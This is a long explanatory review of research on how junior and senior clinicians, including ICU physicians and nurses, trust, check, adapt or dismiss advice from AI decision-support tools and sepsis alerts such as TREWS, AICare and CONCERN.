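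Resisting advice isn't always a sign of skill, either. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study with a real AI tool, found that when the tool disagreed with their first diagnosis, professors accepted its diagnosis in 66% of cases, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%. Clinicians who accepted it were right 96% of the time. When professors rejected it, they were right in only 11 of 26 cases.

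### Why the ICU gap looks smaller

The most likely reason is that the Imperial errors were easy to see. The researchers made them extreme on purpose to find out how often physicians would follow plainly dangerous advice. When they tested the cases on other doctors beforehand, 93% of the judgments agreed with their labels of safe and unsafe. A junior with a year in the ICU can tell that stopping noradrenaline is wrong for a patient in severe shock. Borderline advice, such as a dose 50% too high, would probably have misled more physicians and might have revealed a difference between juniors and seniors.

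The physicians weren't rushed, either. The 19 in the companion paper averaged 5.4 minutes per case, while participants in the eardrum study had 30 seconds per image. The Imperial physicians had also chosen their own doses before seeing the AI's. That may have helped, but it can't be enough protection by itself, because the eardrum participants had also committed to a diagnosis first.

Juniors did so well in the combined figure of 94% because they could ask a senior, which wasn't an option in any of the three experiments outside the ICU. Being able to ask doesn't explain why juniors came so close to seniors at stopping the advice on their own.

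ICU physicians may also be unusually willing to overrule a machine. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), critical care physicians improved on poor advice. But the gap may not be much smaller than in the mammography experiment. The Imperial data are consistent with a true difference of up to 22 points, close to the 26 points between the least and most experienced radiologists. The tasks also differed, since stopping a bad dose is easier than naming the correct category.

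### The same advice on a night shift

Given 100 unsafe recommendations like those at Imperial, juniors would stop 79 without help, ask about another 15 and let the other 6 through. Seniors would stop 83, ask about 8 and let 9 through. With nobody to ask, 21 would get past the juniors and 17 past the seniors. If juniors asked half as often, 13 or 14 would get past them.

Asking for a second opinion was easy in the simulation, because the physician only had to say that they would like one. At three in the morning, it means waking someone. A resident who saw one recommendation for each of eight patients, and asked as often as the Imperial juniors did, would make five or six calls a night. Few residents would call that often, and most consultants wouldn't welcome it. A tired resident might skip the calls about advice that seems plausible, when a second opinion would be most useful.

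An opinion by phone is also worth less than one at the bedside. The consultant hears the resident's account of the patient, possibly starting with the AI's recommendation, and can't see what the resident has left out. Festor and colleagues suggest that juniors should perhaps use some tools only when they have access to senior advice. If that applied to a tool that recommends doses, juniors in many units couldn't use it at night unless a fellow or consultant were in the building.

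### A wrong dose is not a false alert

The Imperial tool recommended doses, whereas a predictive alert only warns of a risk. A physician who follows a wrong dose recommendation can harm the patient within minutes, but one who responds to a false alert usually just examines the patient unnecessarily. Harm begins only if the physician then orders treatment that the patient doesn't need.

However, a false alert is harder to recognise than an enormous dose of noradrenaline, which looks wrong on the screen. To judge a risk score, the physician has to examine the patient, and a beginner has less experience to draw on. The good performance of the Imperial juniors may therefore not carry over to alerts.

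The influence formula works for risks as well as doses. If a resident thinks a patient has a 10% chance of respiratory failure, sees a score of 31% and revises the estimate to 20%, the influence is (20 − 10) ÷ (31 − 10), or about 0.48. Researchers could compare interns with fellows this way if they asked for an estimate before showing the score.

Some experiments resemble an alert more closely than the dosing task does. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes one in which people monitored patients remotely and judged how likely each was to need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was badly wrong, their performance fell sharply, even though the accompanying data didn't support the prediction.

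False alarms seem to affect beginners most. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall, on brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the number of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 19 to 7 out of 30 among inexperienced readers but stayed at 19 among very experienced ones. An intern who reacted to false alerts in the same way might order unnecessary blood cultures and antibiotics, though a senior could cancel them in the morning.

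False reassurance is more dangerous. When Dusunceli Atman and colleagues showed residents cancer cases with risk estimates that were too low, early-stage residents chose the right management 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimates were correct. Advanced residents chose correctly in 96% of the cases with misleading estimates. In an ICU, the equivalent would be an error of omission, in which an intern trusts a low score and doesn't call anyone.

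## Do senior clinicians trust predictions less, and use them differently?

In two recent surveys, senior clinicians said they were almost as willing to use AI as anyone else. Earlier experiments, summarized in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), had suggested that experienced clinicians often dismiss an AI's recommendations, good or bad, while novices follow bad ones too readily. That paper's own study of ICU staff did not match this pattern. It is harder to establish whether seniors use AI differently, because the largest experiment on ICU physicians included nobody with less than three years in an ICU.

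### What seniors say

*Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians* (Giebel, Raszke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 445 physicians with ICU experience between August and October 2024. Senior and chief physicians made up 92.1% of them, and about half had more than ten years in intensive care. They rated twelve statements about AI in general, such as "I am afraid of AI", from 1 to 5. With scores for the negative statements reversed, the average was 3.61, which is mildly positive.

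So these seniors are not hostile to AI, but the survey included too few juniors to show whether seniors are more wary. Attitudes did not differ significantly between age groups, but only 30 respondents were 40 or younger, and their average score could easily be off by a quarter of a point. The clearest difference the researchers found was about that size. The 102 physicians who had knowingly used AI at work scored roughly 0.23 points higher than those who had not. Using AI may have improved their attitudes, or people who already liked it may have sought it out. Only 8.3% of the physicians contacted returned the questionnaire, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

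*Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals* (Theilen, Kramer and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of ranks. Its 510 respondents, mostly European, included 66 residents, 160 specialists, 220 senior physicians and 41 clinic directors. They answered between January and July 2023, and only two mentioned language models such as ChatGPT, so their views concern an earlier generation of tools. The AI products they named most often were a ventilator that adjusts its own settings and an index that predicts low blood pressure.

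The researchers measured how answers varied with experience using Spearman's ρ, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no consistent trend.

| Answer | Clinical experience | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to use AI decision support | −0.11 | −0.16 |
| Finds new digital tools easy to learn | −0.21 | −0.24 |

More experienced staff were very slightly less willing to use AI decision support, with experience accounting for about 1% of the variation in ranked willingness (ρ²). Only 27 of the 510 respondents were unwilling, so the correlation probably reflects how strongly people agreed more than whether they agreed. On a question closer to trust, 93% agreed that such tools would help physicians choose treatments reliably, and the answers did not differ significantly between clinical positions.

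Staff with more ICU experience were also slightly more likely to have come across AI in intensive care (ρ = 0.13). In this survey, people who already knew about AI were more willing to use it and less worried that inaccurate results would mislead them. Yet staff with more experience were slightly less willing to use it. The links between experience and both exposure and willingness are too weak to predict how a particular consultant will react to an alert.

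### Twenty-four clinicians thinking aloud

In a 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 ICU clinicians from one American hospital system to talk through four sepsis cases while choosing whether to start, stop or change fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Fifteen were attendings, six were advanced practice providers and three were fellows. They handled one case alone and the other three with advice from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician, a model trained on past ICU patients to learn which treatments were associated with survival. The researchers picked moments when the model's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done.

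From the recordings they identified four patterns:

| Pattern | People | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Never let it affect a decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took some parts and left others, such as accepting the fluid but delaying the vasopressor |
| Consider | 3 | Adopted it whole when unsure, rejected it whole when confident |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least some part every time |

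The researchers saw no apparent link between these patterns and seniority. Five of the seven people who ignored the AI were attendings, but attendings made up 15 of the 24 participants, so seven people chosen at random would typically include four or five. Both people in the "trust" group were attendings, which would happen by chance 38% of the time.

The least experienced participant, a fellow with under a year in the ICU, was among those who ignored the advice, saying of one patient that fluids "would be the first thing I do for her, for sure." After seeing a chart on which the recommended treatment scored well, an attending with more than ten years' experience said, "Well then I'm gonna have to go with that." With 24 participants and three assisted decisions each, the study could have missed a moderate difference between ranks, but its results are hard to reconcile with a rule that seniors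 dismiss advice and juniors obey it.

Experience may have mattered more in how clinicians responded to information about their peers' choices. With their last case, all 24 participants also saw how often past clinicians had chosen each treatment for similar patients. Four found this reassuring, and none of them had more than ten years in the ICU. Three others, all attendings, worried that it would teach novices other people's mistakes, and two of those three had more than ten years. "I'm highly suspect of what other people do," one said. This is a hint at most, because chance alone would place the two most experienced of these seven people among the objectors about one time in seven. The pattern is plausible, though, because a fellow has more to learn from what colleagues usually do than an attending who thinks many of them give too much fluid.

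Some of the scepticism was well founded, because it drew on knowledge missing from the model. The model sorted fluid doses into bands, and one of its standard amounts was 75 ml over four hours, which an attending compared to "sprinkling water on her." Eleven participants said they would want information the model lacked, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs, which shows whether more fluid is likely to help.

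### Improving on bad advice

Some of the same researchers later tested a much larger group for this habit of partly following advice. In an experiment published in October 2026, Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six difficult sepsis cases each. Of these physicians, 105 had more than ten years of ICU experience, 105 had five to ten, and 18 had three to five. More than three-quarters rated themselves expert at treating sepsis.

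For each patient, the physician chose one of 14 to 16 combinations of fluids, diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) and vasopressors for the next four hours. Five specialists with 15 to 22 years in intensive care had already scored every combination without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had the highest score for that patient. Each patient had between one and four optimal choices.

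The AI found the 100 most similar past patients and compared their death rates after each treatment. Across 6,928 earlier patients, its recommendations had looked better than what clinicians did, but not in complicated cases, which were the only kind used in the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three forms of advice, and every physician also decided one case without advice.

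| Advice shown | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by simply following it. They also did significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid. They did about nine points better than physicians without advice, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077 after adjustment). The researchers had expected the less directive formats to protect physicians from bad advice, but those formats did not.

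To explain this, they propose an indirect influence that they call advice adaptation. A physician sees a recommendation that looks wrong, reconsiders the patient, and moves part of the way towards the recommendation. For one patient with a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53, physicians who saw the AI's recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely to choose a plan that made the vasopressor conditional on how the patient responded to fluid. The AI could not have recommended a conditional plan, because its list of treatments didn't include any.

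The researchers measured adaptation by arranging the treatments on a grid, with fluids and diuretics along one side and vasopressors along the other. Physicians chose the AI's preferred treatment 8.0% of the time without seeing its recommendation and 26.8% of the time when they saw it. Another 33.2% of the choices made with a recommendation were one step away from it on the grid. A hospital that recorded only whether physicians followed the advice would count 73% of these choices as rejections, although nearly half of those were close to the recommendation.

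Physicians adapted the recommendations selectively. The share who chose a neighbouring treatment rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the recommendation was poor, though this increase was not significant by itself, and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good. But physicians did not adopt the exact recommendation significantly more often when it was good than when it was poor, so they were still prone to accepting bad advice outright.

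The success of adaptation may also reflect the particular cases used. Treatments next to a poor recommendation were much more likely to be optimal than treatments further away, so a physician who moved one step towards the advice, for whatever reason, had a good chance of choosing the best treatment. If the best treatment had been at the opposite corner of the grid, the same move would have done harm. Six cases are too few to tell how often the best treatment is close to a bad recommendation.

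Sivaraman and colleagues did not compare more and less experienced physicians, so their experiment shows how a mostly senior group handles advice but not whether juniors handle it differently. They have released the physicians' de-identified answers, so someone could make part of the comparison. But only about 35 physicians with more than ten years' experience would have seen the single recommendation, making perhaps 130 decisions between them. The difference between them and their less experienced colleagues would have to be around 17 percentage points for an analysis to have a good chance of detecting it, and the data don't include interns or residents.

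In written comments, 15 physicians said the AI might be useful for less experienced staff. Duke's attendings had said much the same about Sepsis Watch. They may be right, but the experiment couldn't test this because none of its participants were inexperienced enough.

### What reaches the attending on rounds

In experiments, the advice appears on the physician's own screen, but on a real unit a senior physician often hears about a patient from someone else first. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues followed six critical care teams on morning rounds in four American hospitals for *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), before introducing any AI tool. Each team visited about five to ten patients in two hours. Bedside nurses and trainees reported on each patient and recommended what to do, the group discussed the case, and the attending or an advanced practice provider approved the plan.

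If a model had flagged one of those patients overnight, the attending would probably have heard about it along with the resident's interpretation and the nurse's account. An attending who then decides against antibiotics may be rejecting the model's prediction or the resident's reading of it, or may have noticed something on the examination. The hospital's records would look the same in each case, so it is difficult to study senior physicians' trust from alert logs when junior staff have already dealt with the alert before the attending decides.

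The interviews after rounds suggest that seniors would want predictions more for later decisions about sepsis than for initial treatment. Clinicians said they already give antibiotics and fluids readily when they first suspect sepsis, because waiting is more dangerous than overtreating, so they saw little for AI to add. They were less sure about how much fluid to give later, when to withdraw treatments, and what to make of a patient who still needed vasopressors after several days. One physician wanted something to interrupt habitual thinking with a prompt to "take a step back and pause."

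Ordinary sepsis alerts are designed for the early stage, where these clinicians felt they needed the least help. A senior clinician who finds such alerts useless might still welcome a prediction of whether a patient will cope without vasopressors tomorrow. Asking seniors whether they trust "predictions" doesn't distinguish between these two uses.

The same researchers gave 25 fellows four sepsis cases, three of them with various kinds of AI information. One case was a man in his seventies whose lungs may have been taking on too much fluid. Of the 19 fellows whose screen mentioned diuretics as a possibility, 12 considered them and nine of those gave them. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered them. Seeing diuretics listed seems to have been enough to make some fellows consider them. Sivaraman and colleagues did not run these cases with attendings, and they note that more experienced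 clinicians might reason differently.

### Who checked the prediction in AICare?

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, set out to compare seniors with juniors. Their tool, AICare, predicts whether a dialysis patient will die within a year, or whether a woman carrying more than one baby will give birth early. It plots the predicted risk across the patient's past visits, ranks the measurements behind the prediction, and adds a summary written by a language model. Sixteen clinicians in China, nine classed as senior and seven as junior, assessed five patients with AICare and five without.

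The study's setting was very different from that of an ICU alert. Participants reviewed patient records instead of treating patients, the risks developed over weeks or months, and nothing interrupted their work. But the researchers recorded how participants used the predictions as well as what they thought of them. They had usable screen recordings for all nine seniors and three of the juniors.

| Average | Seniors (9) | Juniors (3) |
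|---|---|---|
| Inspecting points on the risk curve | 2.13 times | 0.60 times |
| Paging through the list of risk factors | 2.04 times | 0.93 times |
| Comparing past trends with current values | 1.69 times | 0.40 times |
| Time per patient with AICare | 132 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Time per patient without it | 114 seconds | 111 seconds |

The seniors did significantly more of all three kinds of checking than the juniors. Consistent with this, the seniors slowed down with AICare and the juniors sped up, but the differences in time were not significant. Zhu and colleagues conclude that seniors challenged the AI's reasoning, while juniors used the tool to support their own analysis. One resident, for example, looked at the overall curve first to get a sense of the patient's risk.

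Heavy checking is poor evidence of distrust, because the seniors who checked so much did not report less trust than the juniors. They rated their trust in AICare at 5.37 out of 7, compared with the juniors' 4.94, and rated its features slightly less useful, but both differences could easily be due to chance in groups this small. One chief physician described using the tool as "a process of verification and comparison", which sounds like someone willing to rely on it after checking it.

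The same chief physician's checking caught an error in the written summary, which had flagged digestive disease in a patient whose record showed none. At the one hospital where the researchers analysed accuracy, five seniors made 14 correct assessments out of 25 without AICare and 20 out of 25 with it, while three juniors made 11 out of 15 without it and 9 out of 15 with it. Neither change was statistically significant, so these results don't establish that checking made the seniors more accurate.

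A bigger problem with the comparison is that two of the seven juniors were probably experienced nurses. The researchers define a junior as someone with five years' experience or less, but they list only five such participants. They count three juniors among the eight participants from the hospital in Xuzhou, where only one, a resident, had so little experience. The other two are most likely the two nurses from that hospital, who each had 11 to 15 years' experience. One was an associate chief nurse. All three juniors with screen recordings seem to have come from that hospital.

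If so, the table compares nine doctors with a group of one resident and two experienced nurses. The nurses may have checked less because predicting a patient's death within a year isn't normally their job, or because nurses and doctors look for different things on a screen. The study still shows how differently people can use the same prediction, but it is weak evidence that seniority explains the difference.

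### Experienced and novice nurses

AICare appears to group veteran nurses with juniors, which shows how easily seniority comes to mean rank among doctors. A charge nurse with 15 years in one ICU has seen far more patients deteriorate there than a second-year resident, and more than many fellows. Yet Giebel and colleagues surveyed only physicians, only 23 of the 510 people surveyed by Theilen and colleagues were not physicians, and neither sepsis treatment study by Sivaraman and colleagues included bedside nurses. None of this work can show whether experienced nurses respond to alerts differently from new ones.

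The AICare interviews show that experienced nurses can be as critical as doctors. The associate chief nurse doubted that uric acid deserved the weight the model gave it in every patient. The other nurse liked seeing the risk change over time and thought of the tool as "a small alarm bell" that could help when talking to patients at follow-up visits.

The best clue is the Brisbane nurses' account of colleagues who held back from emergency calls because of a low score. A nurse's experience may therefore matter most when there is no alert. A new nurse who is worried but unsure may take a low score as a reason to wait, while an experienced one may call anyway. Experience could also make a nurse slower to go to the bedside when the model flags a dangerously fast heart rate after surgery, because nearly all of the hundreds the nurse has seen were harmless.

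The Chicago interviews compared views by years in practice, but they combined nurses with doctors and collected only opinions. A direct test would have nurses with, say, under two years in the ICU and nurses with over ten care for the same simulated patients. Some patients would deteriorate with an alert, some would deteriorate without one, and others would have a false alert. The researchers would measure how quickly the nurses went to the bedside and called for help.

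### Better judgment, less need or overconfidence?

A senior physician may dismiss an alert for at least three reasons. The physician may be better at recognizing that the alert is false, may already know about the problem that a correct alert has flagged, or may be wrongly sure that nothing is the matter. A hospital would want to respond to these cases very differently, but they can look almost identical in its records.

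In the invented ICU, three attendings each receive all 128 alerts, 32 of which are correct. All three correctly take no action on the 96 false alerts.

| Attending | Crises recognised before the alert | Other crises acted on after it | Alerts that changed nothing | Crises missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alerts well | 24 | 7 of 8 | 121 | 1 |
| Rarely needs them | 31 | 1 of 1 | 127 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 24 | 1 of 8 | 127 | 7 |

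The attending who rarely needs alerts and the overconfident attending both take no new action on 127 of the 128 alerts, but only the overconfident one misses any crises, seven in all. Even the attending who judges alerts well appears to ignore 95% of them.

Nurses, interns and senior physicians differ in how they respond when their first judgement was wrong and the alert is right. To find those cases, researchers have to record each clinician's risk estimate before showing the alert. They also need enough correct alerts about crises that seniors haven't already recognised, which may be rare in an ICU.

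The October 2026 experiment came close, but physicians made their unaided decision about a different patient from the ones they saw advice on. Its results do suggest that physicians could be overconfident, since most called themselves experts, yet without advice they chose an optimal treatment less than half the time. However, a physician who missed the top-scoring treatment may still have chosen a reasonable one. Picking at random would have succeeded between 6% and 29% of the time, depending on the patient, and the specialists who set the standard rated 28 of the 88 options so differently that they had to discuss them.

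More worryingly, one attending in the 2023 study, who had more than ten years' experience, said that a tool might win people over by showing that it agreed with their own decisions 95% of the time. Such a tool could correct that attending in at most one case in twenty. Five participants, most of them among the more experienced, judged the AI by how closely it matched their own practice. That test is sensible only if their practice is reliably right, and good clinicians often disagree about fluids in sepsis.

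Outside the ICU, the professors who diagnosed ear disease were wrong more often than right when they overruled the AI tool, so they were overconfident at least some of the time. In the Imperial simulation, seniors asked for a second opinion less often, which could mean either that they needed one less or that they were too confident.

Studying how senior physicians respond to alerts about cases they know less well would also help show whether they dismiss alerts because they already know the information or because they are overconfident. An attending who dismisses sepsis alerts as redundant should pay more attention to a warning about an unfamiliar complication, or about a patient the resident has described over the phone at night. An overconfident attending would dismiss those warnings just as readily.

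## Does practice with an alert build trust in it?

At five Johns Hopkins hospitals, providers who had recently used a sepsis alert were more likely to respond promptly to the next one. This could mean that practice builds trust, but it could also mean that some providers liked the tool from the start.

Even doctors with years of experience have no practice with a new tool, and they can begin to judge it only once their hospital turns it on. A senior cardiologist quoted in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* said of AI, "It needs to prove that it works safely in our patients."

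### Two years of TREWS

TREWS is the machine-learning sepsis model that marks patients with an icon instead of interrupting anyone. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) analysed its use between April 2018 and March 2020. The journal version appeared in 2022 as *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*.

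The model screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591. Providers could click the icon to see which measurements contributed to the alert and to record whether the patient had sepsis. Responding was optional, but 1,965 providers did so at least once. They evaluated 89% of alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

Mayo clinicians responded to the icons far less often, but they had to reply by email, whereas TREWS users responded on the same page where they could order treatment. The Hopkins hospitals also trained their staff, and a nurse could screen an alert and pass it to a provider. Three hours is a long time in an ICU, though, and only 53% of alerts were evaluated within one hour.

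By the criteria the researchers applied afterwards, 25% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That figure, rather than the 38%, is the positive predictive value. Providers confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated on patients who met the criteria, and about a quarter of the alerts they evaluated on patients who didn't. Some of the patients who didn't meet the criteria may have had sepsis by a different definition, since experts disagree about how to identify it from records.

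Henry and colleagues then looked for factors that predicted a prompt evaluation, and for factors that predicted a dismissal when the patient did have sepsis. A ratio above 1 means the response was more likely.

| Factor | Evaluated within three hours (95% interval) | Dismissed a true case (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Provider had evaluated another alert in the past 30 days | 1.22 (1.19–1.26) | 0.66 (0.56–0.73) |
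| Provider worked in the emergency department | 1.22 (1.14–1.32) | 0.47 (0.40–0.54) |
| Unit had many alerts in the past 24 hours | 0.94 (0.91–0.96) | 1.01 (0.90–1.13) |
| Alert came between 3 p.m. and 11 p.m. | 0.98 (0.95–1.00) | 1.20 (1.09–1.33) |
| Alert came between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. | 1.01 (0.97–1.04) | 1.19 (1.07–1.36) |
| Patient was more severely ill than the median | 0.97 (0.94–1.01) | 1.46 (1.28–1.66) |

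If providers who hadn't recently used TREWS evaluated 70% of alerts in time, a ratio of 1.22 would mean that recent users evaluated about 85%.

Evening and night staff evaluated alerts about as promptly as other staff, but dismissed more of the true ones. The researchers suspect workload is the cause, because emergency departments fill up through the day and a tired physician may find it quicker to dismiss an alert than to complete the page. The last row is the most worrying for intensive care, where most patients are severely ill and a second serious illness can hide the signs of sepsis.

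The study has no separate ICU results because there were too few alerts outside the emergency department to analyze the inpatient units separately. The researchers also lacked data on providers' professional backgrounds, so they could not compare attendings with interns. Two of the researchers, Henry and Saria, had a financial interest in the system, as did the university. All three were entitled to income under a license agreement with Bayesian Health, a company Saria founded.

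### Practice or willingness?

In this study, clinicians counted as "experienced" if they had evaluated even one other alert in the past 30 days. A physician who had evaluated 200 alerts before taking six weeks' leave would count as inexperienced on returning.

That definition can make practice seem to have an effect even when nobody has learned anything. Suppose 100 providers each received one alert last month. Half are keen and have a 90% chance of evaluating any alert in time, while the other half are reluctant and have a 60% chance.

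| Last month's alert | Keen providers | Reluctant providers | Chance of evaluating the next alert in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated | 45 | 30 | 78% |
| Not evaluated | 5 | 20 | 66% |

The "experienced" group is 1.18 times as likely to respond, close to the 1.22 that Henry and colleagues found. They acknowledge this possibility, which they call dispositional trust. They also suggest that familiarity may have made the system seem easier to use or more accurate, which would be learned trust, but their data can't separate the two explanations.

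The lower rate of dismissals among recent users doesn't establish that practice improved their judgment, because the analysis included only patients who had sepsis. A provider who confirmed every alert without looking would never dismiss a true case. The researchers don't report how often recent users confirmed false alerts, which would also be needed to judge whether they improved.

Most providers can't have had much practice. The 1,965 providers evaluated alerts on 28,243 patient visits, an average of about 14 each, about four of them for patients with sepsis. Emergency physicians must have seen far more than the average, and many ward physicians hardly any. For 14 alerts, the margin formula used earlier for bedside nurses gives about 23 percentage points, so nurses aren't the only ones who see too few true alerts to learn quickly.

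A better test would follow each provider from their first alert and compare their later responses with their earlier ones. Henry and colleagues suggest letting staff practise with TREWS in simulations. A hospital could give this practice to a random half of its new staff to find out whether it changes how they handle real alerts.

Seeing alerts is also different from using them, and repeated exposure can lead people to ignore them. In TREWS, prompt evaluation was slightly less likely on days with many alerts. In Chicago, the people who dealt with Epic's alert most often liked it least. Junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described failing to notice alerts or processing them only superficially.

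Clinicians whose trust in an alert falls over a year may sometimes be judging it correctly. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that the positive predictive value stayed low even if the software issued no further alerts for eight hours after each one.

### Confirmed alerts and survival

Patients did better when a provider confirmed a TREWS alert quickly. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. After adjustment for how sick the patients were, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a provider confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. In the adoption study, prompt confirmation was associated with antibiotics being ordered 1.85 hours sooner.

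The 3.3-point difference is between patients whose providers responded differently to an alert. Every patient in the comparison had one, so the difference doesn't estimate how many lives the alert saved. Like the nurses' answers in San Diego, the providers' responses partly reflect how the patient looked, and adjusting for severity can't fully correct for that. The patients whose alerts providers dismissed were more often severely ill, with other problems that could have killed them. To measure the alert's own effect, a hospital would have to show it for some patients and withhold it for similar ones, preferably at random.

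### What clinicians wanted to see first

In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues examined how trust in TREWS had formed. Between October 2018 and April 2019, they interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a community hospital, all of whom had used TREWS for at least six months. Four of the physicians and four of the nurses worked in critical care. Because the hospital was non-teaching, the interviews provide little evidence about interns and residents.

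Everyone preferred TREWS to the fixed-rule pop-up it had replaced. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test, even after the provider had ruled out sepsis. TREWS may have looked better here than it would have elsewhere because it replaced a bad alert.

Most of the 20 clinicians couldn't explain how TREWS differed from a fixed rule, and some wrongly thought it just checked whether measurements had crossed set limits. This didn't bother them much. They had watched how it behaved with different kinds of patients, heard colleagues or department heads recommend it, and questioned the people who built it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether it had been tested on patients like those in the physician's own department.

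They could also check each alert at the bedside. At the staff's request, the developers had made this version wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, so there was usually a sign they could look for. That probably helped people trust the alert, but it also reduced the warning time, which is the main reason for having a predictive alert. When asked what would persuade them to act before a patient had symptoms, clinicians suggested evidence from a clinical trial, or seeing someone dismiss an alert on a patient who later turned out to have sepsis.

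That second kind of evidence is scarce. In the adoption study, providers evaluated but did not confirm alerts on 2,215 patients with sepsis, about one such patient per provider over the whole period. Like Duke's physicians, the providers might never learn which patients these were.

In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) compared nurses with prescribers. Starting in December 2020, they recruited eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant from two hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. All had worked with CONCERN, a machine-learning model that shows a patient's risk of getting worse as a green, yellow or red circle. None worked in intensive care. They knew the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, which may have softened their criticism.

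Both groups mostly judged the tool by whether it agreed with them. One nurse said that seeing a green circle for a worrying patient would reduce trust in the tool. Others minded disagreement less, because they treated the circle as only one piece of information and saw no harm in a second look at a patient.

Agreement with a nurse's judgment is an especially poor test of CONCERN because the model relies on nurses' charting. Nurses chart differently when they are worried, so the model uses the content and frequency of their notes, how often they record and comment on vital signs, and the drugs they give. A worried nurse may check a patient's blood pressure every 15 minutes, see the circle turn red, and take it as confirmation, when the model has partly detected the nurse's own concern. A physician elsewhere in the hospital learns from the same red circle that the nurse may be worried, and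 one physician valued it for that reason.

The two groups' requirements were largely the same, but some nurses also wondered whether their charting suited the model. A few had changed their charting, or said they would, to make the score match their view of the patient. That could make the score less reliable, because the model was trained on notes that nurses wrote without the score in mind. Another nurse wrote a note at the end of every shift whether or not anything had happened, and so doubted that the frequency of notes meant anything.

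Among the prescribers, one physician wanted a published, peer-reviewed study, and another said a colleague's story of catching a deteriorating patient early would be very persuasive. A third wanted to know which patients the developers had trained the model on. Several clinicians expected to rely on such a tool more at night, when they cover more patients and know them less well. In the TREWS logs, providers dismissed more true alerts at night, which hints at the opposite, though they were using a different tool.

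### Following trust over time

One round of interviews can't show trust changing. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session. It cites a field study of logistics professionals who came to trust an AI over time even though they knew it was imperfect. Clinicians in Kenya described something similar in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. They were sceptical of a generative AI adviser at first, and some feared it would replace them, but their confidence grew with training and support from colleagues. However, they were describing this from memory, and the training makes it hard to tell what practice alone contributed.

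Trust in an alert doesn't have to rise steadily with practice. Götz, Eichenbrenner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Staff Acceptance of an AI-Supported Radar-Based Bed-Exit Surveillance System*, surveyed staff on a Basel hospital ward for older patients with delirium about a radar alarm that warns when a patient is leaving the bed. The adjusted chance of a positive answer was 95% in 2021, when staff had just tried the alarm alongside a rival system, 74% in 2022 and 86% in 2024. Between the first and last surveys, favorable ratings for ease of use rose by 14 percentage points, while those for false alarms fell by 42. Staff seem to have found the alarm easier to use but less accurate than they had hoped, although no single item changed significantly after correction for testing fourteen items.

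The Basel surveys were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't tell whether individuals changed their minds or different people answered. The low point also came during COVID-19, when staff had to put on protective clothing to respond to alarms in isolation rooms.

*DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) followed the same physicians as they rated an AI assistant each day for a five-day working week. Ratings didn't change significantly among the ten who completed every day, but a study this small and short could easily miss a real change.

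The most detailed record of the same clinicians' trust over successive cases comes from an experiment published in October 2026, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through a paid online panel, which did not verify their credentials. Each participant read 21 short cases with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, accepted or rejected the advice, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. They then learned whether the advice had been right. The first four recommendations were correct, the next two were wrong, and 11 of the 21 were wrong overall.

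Half of the participants saw one set of cases and half saw another. Trust fell by about 0.06 points per case in the first group, or more than a point over the session, but stayed level in the second. The second group also had a 45-second limit, so it is unclear whether the cases or the time pressure caused the difference.

Participants did not clearly get better at rejecting wrong advice, even though they had immediate feedback on every case, which ICU staff almost never get. They accepted the first wrong recommendation 41% of the time (28 of 68) and later ones 51% of the time (346 of 680). The later errors may have been harder to spot, so participants may still have learned something from the feedback.

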